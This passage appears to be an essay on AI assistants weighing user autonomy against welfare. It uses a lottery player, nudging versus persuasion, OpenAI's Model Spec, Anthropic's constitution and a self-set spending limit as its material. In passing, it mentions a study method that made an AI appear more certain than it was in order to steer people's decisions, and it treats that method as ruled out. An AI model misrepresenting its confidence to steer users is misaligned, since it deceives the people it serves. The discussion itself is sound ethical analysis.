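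An assistant that follows the right role-specific standards can still do damage if its human model is misspecified. To put the woman's values ahead of her request, it has to know what she values, and much of its evidence is what she does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, and that preferences are an adequate target for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to weigh quality against cost.

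### Treating users as capable

Respect can be a reason for an assistant to treat people as capable of running their own lives, even when this is a bad prediction of what they will do. Similarly, a librarian will lend you a 900-page novel without predicting that you will finish it.

Hausman and Welch defend a view of this kind. According to Infante and colleagues, Hausman and Welch define autonomy as people's control over their own evaluations and choices. Rational persuasion respects that control, while a nudge that exploits a flaw in someone's decision-making reduces it. Telling the woman that she has a 1 in 960 chance of winning over 40 years is persuasion, whereas hiding the "buy" button at the bottom of the page because she rarely scrolls that far is a nudge, even if it saves her money.

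The assistant can also try to persuade her by starting from her own reasons. If she buys tickets for the daydream, one ticket gives her a week of it at an average loss of $1. The other four cost her another $4 a week on average and may add very little to it. She might be glad to hear this, or she might reply that five tickets make the dream feel more real. Either way, the assistant would learn something about why she buys five tickets that it could not learn from her purchases alone.

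Respect matters more as prediction improves. A lottery company with an accurate model of the woman could send her an offer on the evening when she is least able to resist it. An assistant that is allowed to persuade her only with good reasons can't use the model this way.

Respect for people's judgment can become an excuse for neglecting them. The earlier answer about painkillers assumes a capable reader, but she could still be hurt if she stops reading before the warning in the last line. An assistant can avoid this by assuming she is capable when it decides what it is allowed to do, and by predicting realistically how she will read when it decides how to inform her. It would put the warning first, because people skim, and leave the decision to her.

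Sunstein and Thaler argue that some influence on people is unavoidable. Something has to be at the front of the cafeteria counter, and an assistant has to mention one option first. Infante and colleagues answer that people who know their choices depend on such details may still want those who act for them to respect those choices. Their argument is about public officials, but it applies even better to a personal assistant. It doesn't settle which option the assistant should mention first, although the assistant could let the user decide the order.

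### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

AI companies' published rules combine respect for users with concern for their welfare. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. It makes as many instructions as possible easy to override, partly to avoid being paternalistic. When it announced an earlier version, OpenAI said that models should help users "make their own best decisions" without steering them toward an agenda, but should give critical feedback when appropriate.

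OpenAI updated the document in August 2026. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) include how models should relate to teenagers and handle false or unsupported premises, but nothing about adults' autonomy. The change about false premises would be relevant if the woman said her numbers were overdue.

In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview" and to give weight to their long-term flourishing. They caution against technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, and against unnecessary warnings and moralizing. For the lottery player, this suggests that Claude should buy the tickets without lecturing her each week, but speak up if they seem to be harming her.

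Claude should basically never deceive the people it talks to, so it could not exaggerate the odds against them for their own good. This also seems to rule out Vodrahalli and colleagues' method, which improved people's decisions by making an AI look more certain than it was.

Askell and Carlsmith accept forms of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". This test resembles purification, so it faces the same objection that reflection may not produce a single answer. An assistant can apply the test more easily than an economist with old survey data can, because it can ask the person to reflect. But the person's answer may depend on how the assistant words the question.

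Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents intend.

### A limit that she set herself

Suppose that in January the woman told the assistant not to let her spend more than $20 a month on tickets. On the third Friday in March, she has already spent $20 and asks for five more tickets. The assistant might well have predicted this in January, but it can't determine from that prediction which instruction to follow.

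Purification favors the January limit if the Friday request is a lapse of self-control, but it may not be. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a snack for the following week, and those who chose late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often. Their hunger explains the difference, but it doesn't show that a healthy snack was the right choice. On a resource-rational view, the limit should count for more if she thought harder about it than about the Friday request, unless she has since learned something relevant, such as that she can easily afford the tickets.

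Her instruction also gave the assistant a job, and it isn't doing that job if it gives way as soon as she objects. Respect for her choices doesn't determine whether the assistant should follow the instruction or the objection, because she chose both.

The assistant could remind her of the limit and ask whether she wants to change it. It then wouldn't have to decide which request reflects her true preference, but the reminder works only if she reads it. If the assistant expects her to click "yes" every time without thinking, a one-day delay might help her more. The best time to offer her the delay was January, when she could have decided for herself how hard the limit should be to change.
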